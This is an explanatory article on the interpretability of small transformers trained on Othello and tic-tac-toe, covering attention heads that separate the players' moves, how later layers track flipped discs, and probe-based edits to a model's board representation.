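Zhang's model raises a different difficulty, because it has no learned positional vectors. It uses *rotary positions*, which rotate pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to their place in the sequence. In the dot product, only the difference between the two angles remains. If the content of the query and key stays fixed, each pair contributes a wave to the score,

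$$a\cos\big(\theta\,(i-j)+\varphi\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the rotation per step and $a$ and $\varphi$ depend on the query and key.

A wave that changes sign at every step needs $\theta = \pi$, a half turn per step. Under the standard formula, the fastest pair turns by only 1 radian per step, about a third of that. With $\varphi = 0$, its contributions at distances 0 to 3 are proportional to 1, 0.54, −0.42 and −0.99, and they change much too gradually to separate neighbouring moves. Several slow waves can approximate a fast one over a short distance, but only with large terms that nearly cancel. Clean "mine" and "yours" heads should therefore be hard to form in the first layer of such a model.

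Zhang reports that some features of the first MLP indicate the current player. The second layer's heads can use this information, but the first layer's heads can't, because they run before the MLP. It is unclear how the MLP determines whether the move number is odd or even. One possibility is that a head attends equally to every token so far, including the start token. The start token's share of the attention would then fall as the game gets longer, and the MLP could compute the move number from that share.

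The probe results are consistent with such a delay. In Zhang's model, a linear probe for mine, yours and empty gets 79.0% of squares right at the first layer and 98.0% at the fifth. In the 8-layer OthelloGPT, the first-layer figure is 90.8%. If we again assume that the probes get every empty square right, then at the first layer they assign about 60% of occupied squares to the correct player in Zhang's model, compared with about 83% in OthelloGPT. The two models also differ in board size and width, so positional encoding may not fully explain the gap. Zhang doesn't report any attention patterns, and there seems to be no published one-layer Othello model with rotary positions. If this reasoning is right, such a model would play worse than one with learned positional vectors, and its heads would show no clean stripes.

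## What happens in a one-layer model trained on tic-tac-toe?

A one-layer model trained on tic-tac-toe also develops a head that separates the two players' moves, but only from about the fifth move, the earliest a player can win. The model is AlphaToe, which its author described in a July 2025 blog post. It seems to be the only one-layer game model with a published analysis of how the weights produce such a head's attention pattern.

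### The game and the model

In tic-tac-toe, X and O take turns marking the squares of a three-by-three grid, and X usually goes first. The first player to complete a row, column or diagonal wins, and a full board with no completed line is a draw. Marks never move or change owner, and every empty square is a legal move until the game ends.

AlphaToe has a single layer with eight heads of 32 dimensions each and an MLP of 512 neurons. Like OthelloGPT, it receives only a list of moves. It must output the legal next moves during the game and the result once the game is over.

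The author trained the model with *soft targets*, which cover all the correct continuations at each step instead of one sampled move. After X's first move, eight replies are legal. An ordinary target would put all the probability on whichever reply came next in that game, but a soft target can spread it across all eight. In *Learning What's Missing*, Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2025) point out that when many next tokens are possible, training on a single sampled one gives a noisy update. Soft targets remove this source of noise.

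The trained model made no illegal moves and identified wins and draws correctly, so one layer is enough for this game. The remaining question is what the model's attention heads contribute.

### What even attention can do

For the first four moves, the model doesn't need to track which player took which square. Neither player has three marks yet, so nobody can have won, and the legal moves are the squares that don't appear in the list.

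Zsámboki and colleagues studied exactly this problem, which they call the *set complement task*: given a list of tokens without repeats, spread the probability evenly over the missing ones. They analyzed a model with one head, no MLP and no positional embeddings. If its attention is perfectly even, its output after $s$ tokens is

$$f(t_1,\dots,t_s) = B_{t_s} + \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} D_{t_i},$$

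where $B_{t_s}$ is the contribution of the latest token and $D_{t_i}$ is what the head adds for each token it attends to. The model can solve the task if each $D_{t_i}$ lowers the score of its own token relative to the rest.

They proved that for a vocabulary of $v$ tokens, such a model needs at least $v-1$ dimensions in both its embeddings and the vectors the head passes on, and they constructed a model that works with exactly that many. For nine squares the minimum is eight, well below the 32 dimensions of an AlphaToe head.

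They also proved that if a model separates used from unused tokens by a margin of $C$ on lists of one and two tokens, and its scores on single tokens meet a balance condition, then it also separates them on longer lists. The guaranteed margin shrinks to $2C/s$ on a list of $s$ tokens because each token gets a smaller share of the attention. For example, suppose a head lowers the score of each used square by $40/s$. After one move, the reduction is 40, and the used square gets essentially no probability. After eight moves, the reduction is only 5, and the eight used squares together get about 5% of the probability. AlphaToe has seven more heads and an MLP to counteract this.

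Even attention stops being enough at the fifth move. Number the squares 1 to 9 from left to right and top to bottom, and compare these two games:

1, 4, 2, 5, 3

1, 2, 4, 5, 3

In the first game, X takes squares 1, 2 and 3 and wins with the top row. In the second, X takes 1, 4 and 3, which don't form a line, so play continues. As in Othello, attention spread evenly over the moves produces the same result for both games, because they use the same squares and end on the same move.

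### What head 1 does

Head 1 of AlphaToe spreads its attention evenly over all past moves until the players have made five moves, then attends mostly to one player's moves.

The author checked this over 1,000 games by measuring the *entropy* of the head's attention,

$$H_i = -\sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\log_2 A_{ij},$$

which is high when a head spreads its attention and low when it concentrates it. Even attention over six moves has an entropy of 2.58 bits. If the head ignores one player and attends evenly to the other's three moves, the entropy is 1.58 bits, so dropping one player costs a full bit. In AlphaToe, the entropy follows the value for even attention in the early moves and falls below it once a win is possible. The test covers many more games than the single sample behind the one-layer Othello maps. But entropy measures only how concentrated the attention is, and a head that attended to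 the three latest moves would also score 1.58 bits. The attention patterns themselves have to show that the favoured moves belong to one player.

At move 8, the entropy returns to the level of even attention. This is strange because O can win on the eighth move, and the model has to detect the win. It also conflicts with the weight analysis, which finds one of the strongest preferences at position 8. The conflict would disappear if the entropy test numbers moves from zero, since its move 8 would then be the ninth, which fills the board. But the model would still have to tell a win from a draw, and some other head would have to supply the information about who played where.

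### From the weights to the pattern

The author traced the pattern to the positional embeddings in four steps.

Embeddings of odd positions resemble each other, as do embeddings of even positions, so the embeddings encode parity.

The author then passed the embeddings through head 1's query and key matrices and multiplied the results together to get the positional part of the attention score.

The third step was a *singular value decomposition* of the query matrix, which splits the matrix into input directions, each with an output direction and a strength. The strongest input directions are the features of a position's vector that most affect its query.

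Finally, the author projected each positional embedding onto one of these directions. The projections were above 0.5 for positions 6 and 8, below −0.5 for positions 5 and 7, and near zero for the earlier positions.

A simplified version shows how these projections could switch the head on. Suppose the positional score is $q_i k_j$, where $k_j$ is +1 for even positions and −1 for odd ones, and $q_i$ is 0 up to position 4, −1 at positions 5 and 7, and +1 at positions 6 and 8.

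| Moves so far | $q_i$ | Attention to X's moves | Attention to O's moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | −1 | 92% | 8% |
| 6 | +1 | 12% | 88% |

With a query of zero, every past move gets the same score, so attention is even regardless of the keys. Once the query is non-zero, its sign determines which player's moves get more attention. In this example, that is always the player who has just moved, so the head is a "yours" head.

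Either a yours head or a mine head could help detect a win. Only the player who has just moved can have completed a line, and a yours head supplies that player's squares directly. A mine head supplies the other player's squares, which the MLP could compare with all the occupied squares to find those of the player who has just moved.

The keys must mark the early moves as odd or even too, because X's winning line on move 5 consists of moves 1, 3 and 5. This is compatible with early projections near zero, because those projections concern the query, and a head can use different directions for queries and keys. *SVD-Attention*, a method for analyzing attention heads, also distinguishes query directions from key directions.

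The third step has a weakness, though. As *SVD-Attention* (2026) sets out, the attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$(R\,W_Q)^{\top}(R^{-\top}W_K) = W_Q^{\top}W_K,$$

so one could replace $W_Q$ by $R\,W_Q$, adjust $W_K$ to match, and get exactly the same attention from a query matrix with different singular directions. A direction can also be strong in the query matrix and have little effect because the key matrix nearly ignores it. Decomposing the product $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ avoids both problems and gives matched pairs of query and key directions. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) provides theoretical and experimental support for reading such pairs as features the head uses, at least under some conditions. The second step of the AlphaToe analysis does use both matrices, so the parity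 pattern doesn't rest on the query matrix alone. The exact values of the projections deserve less weight.

### The order of learning

AlphaToe first learned not to repeat moves. The separation of the players came later and not at all positions together. Position 8 moved away from zero first. Positions 5 to 7 followed between about epochs 350 and 600, an epoch being one pass through the training data, and the model's errors in calling wins fell over the same period. (Other small transformers also learn parts of a task abruptly.)

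The author's explanation for position 8 is that half of all won games end on the eighth move. Tic-tac-toe is small enough to check this by counting every game. *Number of complete games of n X n tic-tac-toe* (Ferry, 2001) gives 255,168 complete games. *Number of tic-tac-toe games won after n plays* (Bottomley, 2001) lists how many of them end in a win at each move, and *Tic Tac Toe Artificial Intelligence* (Feronato, 2010) reports the same figures from a short program, along with 46,080 draws. The last column below adjusts the counts for games in which both players choose at random among the empty squares. This makes short games much more common, since a given five-move game is 24 times as likely as a given nine-move game.

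| Winning move | Games | Share of wins, each game counted once | Share of wins in random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,440 | 0.7% | 10.9% |
| 6 | 5,328 | 2.5% | 10.1% |
| 7 | 47,952 | 22.9% | 30.3% |
| 8 | 72,576 | 34.7% | 22.9% |
| 9 | 81,792 | 39.1% | 25.8% |

The eighth move accounts for 72,576 of 209,088 wins, or about a third. The reported "half" could refer to wins that come before the board is full, 57% of which fall on the eighth move. It could also refer to the 50.1% of all games, including draws, that last until the ninth move, which is move 8 when counting from zero.

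The general idea may still be right. A full board ends the game with or without a line, so the model can recognize that ending by counting moves, but to recognize a win on the eighth move it has to find the line. If the training games were drawn evenly from the full list, ignoring which player made each move would increase the model's loss most at position 8, and one would expect that position to separate first. Only one game in 177 ends at position 5, so the model has very little to learn from there. If the games came from random play, wins on the seventh move would be more common than wins on the eighth, and frequency alone would not explain why position 8 came first.

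The model's accuracy at identifying wins was about 44% before epoch 350. A model that reported a win whenever the board was full, without tracking either player, would identify 39% of wins if every game counted once. In random play, a model that also recognized wins on the eighth move would identify 49%. The 44% figure is close to both, so we can't tell from it whether the early separation at position 8 was already helping.

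### Does the task's need explain the pattern?

The strongest evidence that it does comes from comparing early and late positions in the same head. The weights and the games are the same, but at the fifth move the correct output starts to depend on who played where. This comparison is cleaner than one between two models trained on different games, which would differ in many other ways.

The link between head 1 and detecting wins is still a correlation. An ablation removed all eight heads together, and the model then repeated moves, which shows that the heads are needed to avoid occupied squares. Any one-layer transformer would fail in this way, because without its heads its predictions depend only on the latest move and its position. The ablation therefore provides no specific evidence about head 1 or about detecting wins.

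A more specific test would force head 1's attention to stay uniform after the fifth move and leave the rest of the model unchanged. If the model relies on this head to find wins, it should confuse pairs of games like the two above while still avoiding occupied squares. If it still identifies wins correctly, other heads must be supplying the same information, which is a real possibility because the author closely examined only one of the model's eight heads.

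*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) reports tests of this sort on a similarly small model, with one layer, two heads and no MLP. The model was trained to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once, and it does so perfectly. By studying the weights and intervening on the embeddings, the researchers found that one head works additively and the other contrastively. The evidence for AlphaToe includes a study of the weights, but no interventions that test the central claim. Like the one-layer Othello maps, this evidence comes from a single training run.

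Othello provides some support for the idea that models learn only the distinctions their task requires. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes models that were trained to predict Othello moves and then trained further to output the whole board. The boards they produced were often wrong but usually allowed the same legal next moves as the real ones, which suggests that the models had recovered little more of the board than the original task required. In Othello, legal moves depend on the colours of the discs from the opening onward, so a model cannot ignore which player owns each piece early in the game, as a tic-tac-toe model can.

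AlphaToe's single layer is another reason its attention is even in the early moves. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, studied whether transformers compute things at one position that are useless there but helpful later, which they call *pre-caching*. They found clear evidence of it in a synthetic task, and in language models it increased with scale. AlphaToe's heads can't do this because no head in a single layer can read what another has written, so tracking the players at move 4 would not help then or later. In a deeper model, the second layer can read what the first layer wrote at earlier positions, so tracking the players could be useful before a win is possible. A two-layer model trained on the same task might therefore show stripes from the first few moves.

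Changing the game would test the explanation more directly. On a four-by-four board where a win takes four in a row, nobody can win before the seventh move, so the heads of a one-layer model should attend evenly to both players' moves for two moves longer than in tic-tac-toe. If the model only has to predict which squares are empty, and never the result, its heads should not distinguish between the players at all.

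## What can one layer not work out, and what do later layers add?

In an Othello game that begins D3, C3, C4, E3, Black places a disc on D3, and White's move to E3 later encloses it between C3 and E3 and turns it white. On Black's next turn, a mine head attends to D3 and C4, the squares where Black has played, even though the disc on D3 is now white. A single layer can compute which squares are occupied and who played on them, but a disc's owner depends on every flip since it was placed, and OthelloGPT needs several more layers to compute this accurately.

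| Move | Discs flipped | D3 afterwards | D4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black D3 | D4 | black | black |
| White C3 | D4 | black | white |
| Black C4 | D4 | black | black |
| White E3 | D3, E4 | white | black |

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts Othello, where a disc may change color several times after it is placed, with chess, where the move list shows directly which piece stands on a square.

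### Why the order of moves matters

Even a perfect record of who placed each disc can leave the board undetermined. Compare these two games:

D3, C3, C4, E3, F6, C5, B2

D3, C3, C4, C5, F6, E3, B2

In both games, Black plays D3, C4, F6 and B2, and White plays C3, C5 and E3. The only difference is that White plays E3 before C5 in the first game and after it in the second. After these moves, White has E4 and Black has D5 in the first game, and the reverse is true in the second. D6 is then a legal move for White only in the first game, and F4 only in the second.

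If the heads of a one-layer model separated the players perfectly and gave equal weight to all of a player's moves, the MLP would receive practically the same input in both games, as it would with even attention. The model would therefore predict the same moves in both games and be wrong about at least one of them.

Heads that favour recent moves avoid this problem, because they give more weight to C5 in the first game and to E3 in the second. In principle, heads with a different weight for every position could preserve the whole order of play, and a large enough MLP could compute the board from that. One layer could therefore have all the information it needs, but its single MLP, with 2,048 neurons in the standard model, would have to work out the consequences of up to 59 moves at once.

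### As many steps as layers

In the opening example, each flip after the first depends on the one before it. Black's move to C4 flips D4 only because White's move to C3 had turned it white, and White's move could flip D4 only because Black's move to D3 had turned it black. A person follows such a chain by updating a board after every move.

A transformer can't update a board move by move like this. In each layer, a head can read only the previous layer's output at earlier positions. To build the board after move 4 from the board after move 3, the model needs the move 3 board one layer earlier, and the move 2 board one layer before that. At one move per layer, an 8-layer model could track only about eight moves. Nanda and colleagues point out that a full game would need as many layers as it has moves, up to 60. *othello gpt 1* calculates in the same way that a six-by-six board would need 31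 layers, although the model it examines seems to need only about five.

The model therefore has to work on the boards at all positions in parallel, using partial results. Probes on the six-by-six model could also recover the board from one move earlier, almost as accurately as the current one, and the discs captured by the latest move. Updating the board move by move would require exactly these two pieces of information, but the network has too few layers to do this for more than a few moves.

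Later layers also let one position use results computed at another. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* tests how much this matters with a "myopic" six-layer Othello model, trained so that the computation at each position serves only that position's prediction, as is true of every one-layer model. Probes found a much weaker representation of the board in this model than in a normally trained one. The myopic model also trained less stably and predicted less accurately, so poorer training could account for part of the difference.

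### What the first layer settles

A disc can change colour but never leaves the board, so the first layer's heads can determine almost completely which squares are empty without tracking flips. In the six-by-six model, a probe for empty squares was 99.99% accurate by the middle of the second layer.

Working out who owns each disc is harder. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measures how well knowing only who placed a disc predicts who owns it now. Using 1,000 random games, Garg trained predictors on summaries of the moves that ignore flips, then compared them with probes on the OthelloGPT that Li and colleagues released. The most detailed summary records whether a square has been played, by which player, and how many moves ago.

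| What the predictor knows | Accuracy on all squares | Accuracy on occupied squares |
|---|---|---|
| The most common state overall | 46% | |
| The square and the move number | 62% | 40% |
| Also whether and by whom the square was played in the last four moves, and its distance from the latest move | 66% | 47% |
| Also who placed a disc there, and how long ago | 81% | 65% |
| OthelloGPT's activations after layer 6 | 99% | |

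(The figures below 50% arise because those predictors often don't know that a square is occupied.)

Placement is thus a fairly weak guide to ownership. It identifies the owner of an occupied square about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. In Garg's test, an older linear probe for black, white and empty gets 74% of squares right. Placement alone gets 80% with the same labels, so the probe's score is no evidence that the model keeps track of flips.

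A probe that classifies each square as mine, yours or empty is already about 91% accurate after the first layer, roughly halfway between the placement figure and a perfect score. The first layer must therefore hold more information about ownership than just who played on each individual square. The same applies to the one-layer models that Hazineh and colleagues trained, where accuracy was similar.

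One explanation is that the first MLP detects some of the flips caused by the latest move. But the model might not need to compute any flips. Garg's summaries each describe a single square, whereas a probe can combine evidence from the whole board. In the opening example, White has played on both sides of D3, so D3 is probably white. Training a predictor on the placements on all squares at once would show how much such guesses contribute, but nobody seems to have done this.

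### How accuracy grows with depth

Nanda and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer of the 8-layer model and tested the probes on 1,000 games. The table also gives the average number of wrong squares on the 64-square board. The last column gives the F1 score of another probe, which identifies the discs the latest move flipped. This score is lowered by both missed flips and false alarms, and is 100 for a perfect probe.

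| After layer | Mine, yours or empty | Wrong squares per board | Flipped discs (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 5.8 | 74.8 |
| 2 | 94.8% | 3.3 | 85.8 |
| 3 | 97.2% | 1.8 | 91.6 |
| 4 | 98.3% | 1.1 | 94.8 |
| 5 | 99.0% | 0.6 | 96.4 |
| 6 | 99.4% | 0.4 | 97.1 |
| 7 | 99.6% | 0.3 | 96.8 |
| 8 | 99.5% | 0.3 | 96.3 |

Hazineh and colleagues report accuracies within 0.1 percentage points of these, though both groups probably examined the same weights. Their linear probe for black, white and empty is about 75% accurate in every layer, so depth doesn't help with those labels.

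Nanda and colleagues also report a baseline of about 35%, from a probe on an untrained network. This is oddly low, since answering "empty" every time would score 46% by Garg's count. Their 61.8% baseline, from always naming the most likely state, is more informative, and Garg's 81% is more informative still.

Each layer's accuracy differs between early and late moves, which the averages don't show. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, the write-up of the bachelor's project that scored every head, reports that each layer represents the board very accurately until some point in the game, then becomes less accurate. This drop presumably comes later in the game for deeper layers, since their average accuracy is higher.

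Later layers may also make up for unrecorded passes, which cause parity-based heads to assign earlier moves to the wrong player. Garg found that the model's top choice was legal 98.67% of the time after an unrecorded pass, compared with 99.94% overall. A model that relied only on parity would predict moves for the wrong player. But passes are most common late in the game, when any empty square is more likely to be legal, so some of these predictions could be legal by chance.

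By the fifth layer, the activations also contain information about the rules. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes there that accurately separated legal moves from three kinds of illegal move: moves onto an occupied square, moves that enclose nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. They chose this layer because probes recover the board state well there, so their results don't show where the information first appears.

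### Which heads the later layers have

Mine and yours heads are common well beyond the first layer. Hazineh and colleagues sorted the 8-layer model's heads into the types described earlier, with the following results.

| Layer | Mine | Yours | First-token | Last-token | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 25.0% | 0% | 0% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.0% |
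| 4 | 87.0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 62.3% | 25.0% | 0% | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 49.9% | 37.5% | 0.0% | 0% | 12.6% |
| 7 | 10.2% | 11.5% | 28.8% | 0% | 49.5% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 26.5% | 25.8% | 23.4% | 24.2% |

Their text says that layers 1 to 4 contain only mine and yours heads, but the table supports this only for layers 3 and 4. Three of the eight heads in layer 1 and two in layer 2 are of another type, probably the ones with fairly even attention described earlier.

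On average, about 45 of the 64 heads (70%) attend to one player's moves. They make up most of the heads in layers 3 to 6 but are much rarer in the last two layers, by which point the model has worked out almost all of the board state. Hazineh and colleagues also observed that the "mine" and "yours" heads in early layers attend to moves from the whole game, while those in later layers attend mostly to the last few moves.

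Many heads still separate the players after the first layer, even though the model already represents the board roughly by then. This may be because the "mine" and "yours" labels swap with every move. In the opening example, the white disc on D3 is "yours" after E3 and becomes "mine" one move later, unless Black flips it.

A head that copies these labels from an odd number of steps back therefore has to swap them, while a head that copies from an even number of steps back has to keep them unchanged. One head can't do both, because it applies the same OV circuit to every position. Mine and yours heads divide the positions so that some heads attend at odd distances and others at even distances, which allows each to have the OV circuit it needs. In the first layer, this division shows who placed each disc, and in later layers it would let the model reuse earlier boards.

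### Carrying colours forward

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* proposes that mine and yours heads copy colours from earlier positions, and calls this mechanism the *previous color circuit*. The heads in effect average several earlier versions of the board. Squares often change colour, so a plain average could be out of date. The circuit favours the latest colour because the heads typically give less weight to older positions and write a stronger colour signal for a square that changed colour at the position they are reading.

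As a made-up example, suppose the weights halve with every step back, and a square last changed colour two moves before the latest one. The boards from that move on make up seven eighths of the average, so the new colour easily outweighs the old one. If the change happened one move before the latest, they make up three quarters. The flip itself also gives a stronger signal, which widens the margin.

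In one example, the representation after the first layer marked a disc as "yours", although it had been "mine" before the latest move. The second layer's attention corrected this to "mine", apparently because the first layer had recorded the disc changing colour three moves earlier. The second layer's MLP then registered that the latest move had flipped the disc again. Most of this step came from one neuron, which seems to respond when a player encloses discs along a particular diagonal.

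To test the idea more widely, the project's author reduced the input to each attention layer to the directions for "mine", "yours" and "flipped", plus the average activation. Over 64,000 games, the colours that the layer produced from this reduced input matched those it produced normally 81.8% of the time, leaving out empty squares. For some combinations of layer, square and move number, agreement reached 97%. With only the flipped direction, agreement was still 76.8%.

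These figures measure how well the simplified circuit reproduces the layer's output, which can itself be wrong. The author calls the circuit a rough approximation of what the attention layers do. Different heads also seem to carry colours for different regions of the board.

### A bag of local rules

In the "bag of heuristics" account, which focuses on the MLPs, the model works out ownership by adding up many local rules. Each rule covers a few squares and is often but not always right. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* gives an example. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the model shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

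This is a reasonable guess, since a legal move has to enclose something and the line through B4 and C4 is one of the few available from the edge. But the rule doesn't depend on who owned B4 and C4 beforehand, so it sometimes fires when it shouldn't. In those cases, the model usually computes the right owner in a later layer. This could explain why accuracy rises gradually over several layers instead of jumping at one.

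The same bachelor's project tested this account but could not confirm it. Its author defined exact flipping rules, each specifying a direction, the number of discs to flip and the opponent's disc at the far end. A neuron counted as following a rule if its average activation over 10,000 games was clearly higher when the rule applied. For each move, the author then replaced the activations of all other neurons in the layer with their averages and checked whether the model still registered the right flips.

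If individual neurons carry out these rules, keeping only the neurons that matched a rule should have been enough. In most layers, this worked no better than averaging out every neuron. It worked better only in the later layers, where so many neurons matched a rule that the test left much of the MLP intact. The author considers this mild evidence against the account and notes that a bug is possible.

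The test might also remove a neuron that carries out the A4 rule, because that rule depends on which squares are occupied, whereas the rules in the test require particular discs to belong to particular players. The result is stronger evidence against the idea that each neuron carries out one exact flipping rule than against the idea that the model uses many overlapping guesses.

The two accounts are compatible, because attention could carry old colours forward while the MLPs apply approximate rules about what the latest move changed. The one example the project traced in detail worked this way, but it doesn't show how often the model does this.

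### Which layers are easiest to describe?

If rules like these account for much of the model's computation, it should be possible to write them down. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to do this with decision trees. Each tree predicts a neuron's activation using up to four successive yes-or-no tests about the current board, the latest move and the discs it flipped.

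In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons (45%). Such neurons were most common in the sixth and seventh layers, where many detect that a particular move is legal. When Singh and colleagues replaced these neurons with their trees, the model still predicted legal moves well, but its predictions became much worse when the neurons were removed.

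More targeted tests had smaller effects. Singh and colleagues removed the neurons that respond to one pattern that makes a move legal, such as a line on a particular diagonal. Outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of cases with that pattern, compared with 0.8% of cases where a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe, but the model can usually find the move in other ways.

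Zhang found what looks like the opposite trend in the six-layer model of six-by-six Othello, where the first layer was the easiest to describe. Zhang broke each MLP's computation into sparse features, then fitted a decision tree to each feature. The table shows how many features the trees described almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99, and how many they described with a score above 0.90.

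| Layer | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.1% | 85% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 76% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 68% |
| 4 | 4.9% | 49% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 58% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 71% |

The fall from 58.1% to 1.8% depends on the strict threshold. With the looser one, the features are hardest to describe in the fourth layer and become easier again towards the end. This is closer to what Singh and colleagues found, although Zhang warns that many of the trees in the last layer are too complicated for a person to understand.

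The two studies also gave their trees different inputs. Zhang's trees could use the history of the game, such as whether anyone had played on a given square, while Singh and colleagues' trees could use only the current board and the latest move. A neuron that tracks who played where would be easy to describe with Zhang's inputs but might look irregular with theirs.

Zhang's examples follow the same progression as the probes. One first-layer feature is active until someone plays on either of two particular squares, which can be determined from the list of moves alone. A fifth-layer feature is active when a particular square holds an opponent's disc, which also depends on flips. Many of the fifth-layer features without a good description seem to help work out where and in which direction discs flip. Zhang attributes most of the failures to describe features to a lack of suitable questions,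 since more powerful classifiers given the same information rarely did much better.

*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to another 8-layer model. In the first layer, the features that best predicted the state of individual squares were mostly about corners and edges. Central squares became more prominent in the second and fourth layers. We would expect this if the first layer relies heavily on placement. Nobody can enclose a corner disc, so whoever places it keeps it, and an edge disc can flip only along the edge. A central disc can flip in every direction, so its state takes more work to determine.

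Du and colleagues also found features in layers 2 to 4 that seemed to mark discs that can never flip again. These features varied between runs of their method and, as the researchers acknowledge, may simply reflect which corners and edges are occupied.

### Models that play by two sets of rules

If the early layers mostly record placements and the later ones work out flips, changing the rule for flipping should affect mainly the later layers. Chawla and colleagues provide a partial test in their MetaOthello experiments. They trained an 8-layer model on an equal mix of ordinary Othello and a variant called NoMidFlip, in which a move flips only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line. The boards are identical until someone encloses three or more discs in a line, so many openings are legal in both games. Even afterwards, the same list of moves gives the same placements and empty squares,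 and only the ownership of discs can differ.

The model used largely the same representation of the board for both games. The directions for "mine", "yours" and "empty" had a similarity of about 0.95 between the two games in the early and late layers, and the "empty" directions were almost identical. The ownership directions differed most for squares whose state often differs between the games, and this relationship became much stronger after the fifth layer.

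Chawla and colleagues also trained probes to estimate which game a list of moves came from. In layers 1 to 4, the probes did no better than a probe given only the moves, but from the fifth layer on they were about 90% accurate. The fourth layer's MLP added substantially to the signal, mainly for squares where the two rules gave different owners. The fifth layer's attention then strengthened it further, mostly through one head.

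Chawla and colleagues could change which rules the model followed by pushing these components towards one game or the other. On lists that were legal in both games, they measured the probability the model gave to moves that were legal in only one. Without steering, 48% of that probability went to moves legal only in ordinary Othello. Steering raised this share to 68% or lowered it to 1%.

A second variant, DelFlank, gave a different result. Its discs start in a more open arrangement, and a move removes the enclosed discs instead of flipping them, so a square can become empty again. The shortcut that lets the first layer identify empty squares in Othello therefore fails. In a model trained on Othello and DelFlank, steering worked in layers 2 and 3 and had essentially no effect in layer 5.

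Chawla and colleagues attribute the earlier decision to how quickly the games diverge. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, they expect only about 19 to be legal in ordinary Othello up to the tenth move, so the model rarely gains anything by keeping both possibilities open. The model may also decide earlier because it has to treat empty squares differently, but the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The depth at which a model applies a rule seems to depend partly on the mix of games in its training data, although Chawla and colleagues tested only one architecture and one random seed.

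## Does the model use what these heads collect?

Changing how the 8-layer OthelloGPT represents a disc changes the moves it predicts, so the model uses its representation of the board. It is not yet known whether the one-layer model uses what its heads collect. The only published test on that model found no effect, but the test could have missed one.

### Patterns, information and use

If a mine head and a yours head have the same OV circuit, their outputs add up to almost what even attention would produce. Striped attention patterns therefore don't prove that a model records who played where.

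The same problem arises in language models. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review a dispute that began in 2019, when Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could lead to identical predictions. Serrano and Smith then found that removing the words with the most attention often made little difference, while removing words with little attention sometimes ruined the result. Michel and colleagues removed each of the 144 heads in BERT, a Google language model, and most contributed little. Voita and colleagues found that heads attending to neighbouring words were among the least important. Mine and yours heads also seem to select which moves to attend to by position, so their neat stripes do not guarantee that the model needs them.

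Kadem and Zheng, citing Wiegreffe and Pinter, call an explanation *plausible* if it makes sense to people and *faithful* if it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the model. "This head collects my moves" is a plausible explanation of a striped pattern, but we can only tell whether it is faithful by changing the model.

Information can also be present in the activations without affecting the output. In their 2025 paper on world models, Li and colleagues give the example of a network whose activations have two parts. A probe finds the board in one part, but the later layers use only the other. This could easily happen in practice, because a linear probe on hundreds of numbers can fit a great many directions.

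### Editing the board in the 8-layer model

In their original OthelloGPT paper, Li and colleagues tested their gradient-descent edits on 1,000 cases, each consisting of an unfinished game, one square and a new state for that square. For an altered board with $N$ legal moves, they took the edited model's top $N$ predictions and counted as errors both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them, so each wrong prediction counts twice.

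Nanda and colleagues repeated the test by adding the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction at every layer. The table gives the average number of errors per case. The "no edit" column compares the model's normal predictions with the altered board.

| Edit | No edit | Gradient descent | Adding or subtracting a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
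| Change a disc's colour after move 30 | 1.99 | | 0.11 |
| Undo a flip by the latest move | 1.69 | | 0.49 |

After a colour edit, the model makes about one wrong prediction per 20 cases, compared with more than one per case without it. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, also reports near-perfect results from simple edits along probe directions.

Li and colleagues tested a second set of 1,000 cases, using boards that no legal game can reach, and gradient edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have memorized the right moves for these boards, so it must be applying something like the rules to the edited state.

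The last row of the table shows a weaker effect. Nanda and colleagues picked a disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted the "flipped" direction, to test whether the model would predict moves as if the flip hadn't happened. It mostly did, but made about five times as many errors as after a direct colour edit. The "flipped" direction therefore affects the model's predictions, but subtracting it doesn't fully restore the old colour.

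A successful edit doesn't prove that the probe has found exactly the direction the model uses. In models trained on two variants of Othello, Chawla and colleagues edited boards from one game using directions learned from the other, and the edits worked nearly as well as those using the correct directions. This was true even for ordinary Othello and DelFlank, whose directions are only moderately similar. One reason could be the strength of the edit. If the added direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the one the model uses, doubling the strength produces the same change along the model's direction as adding the correct one would.

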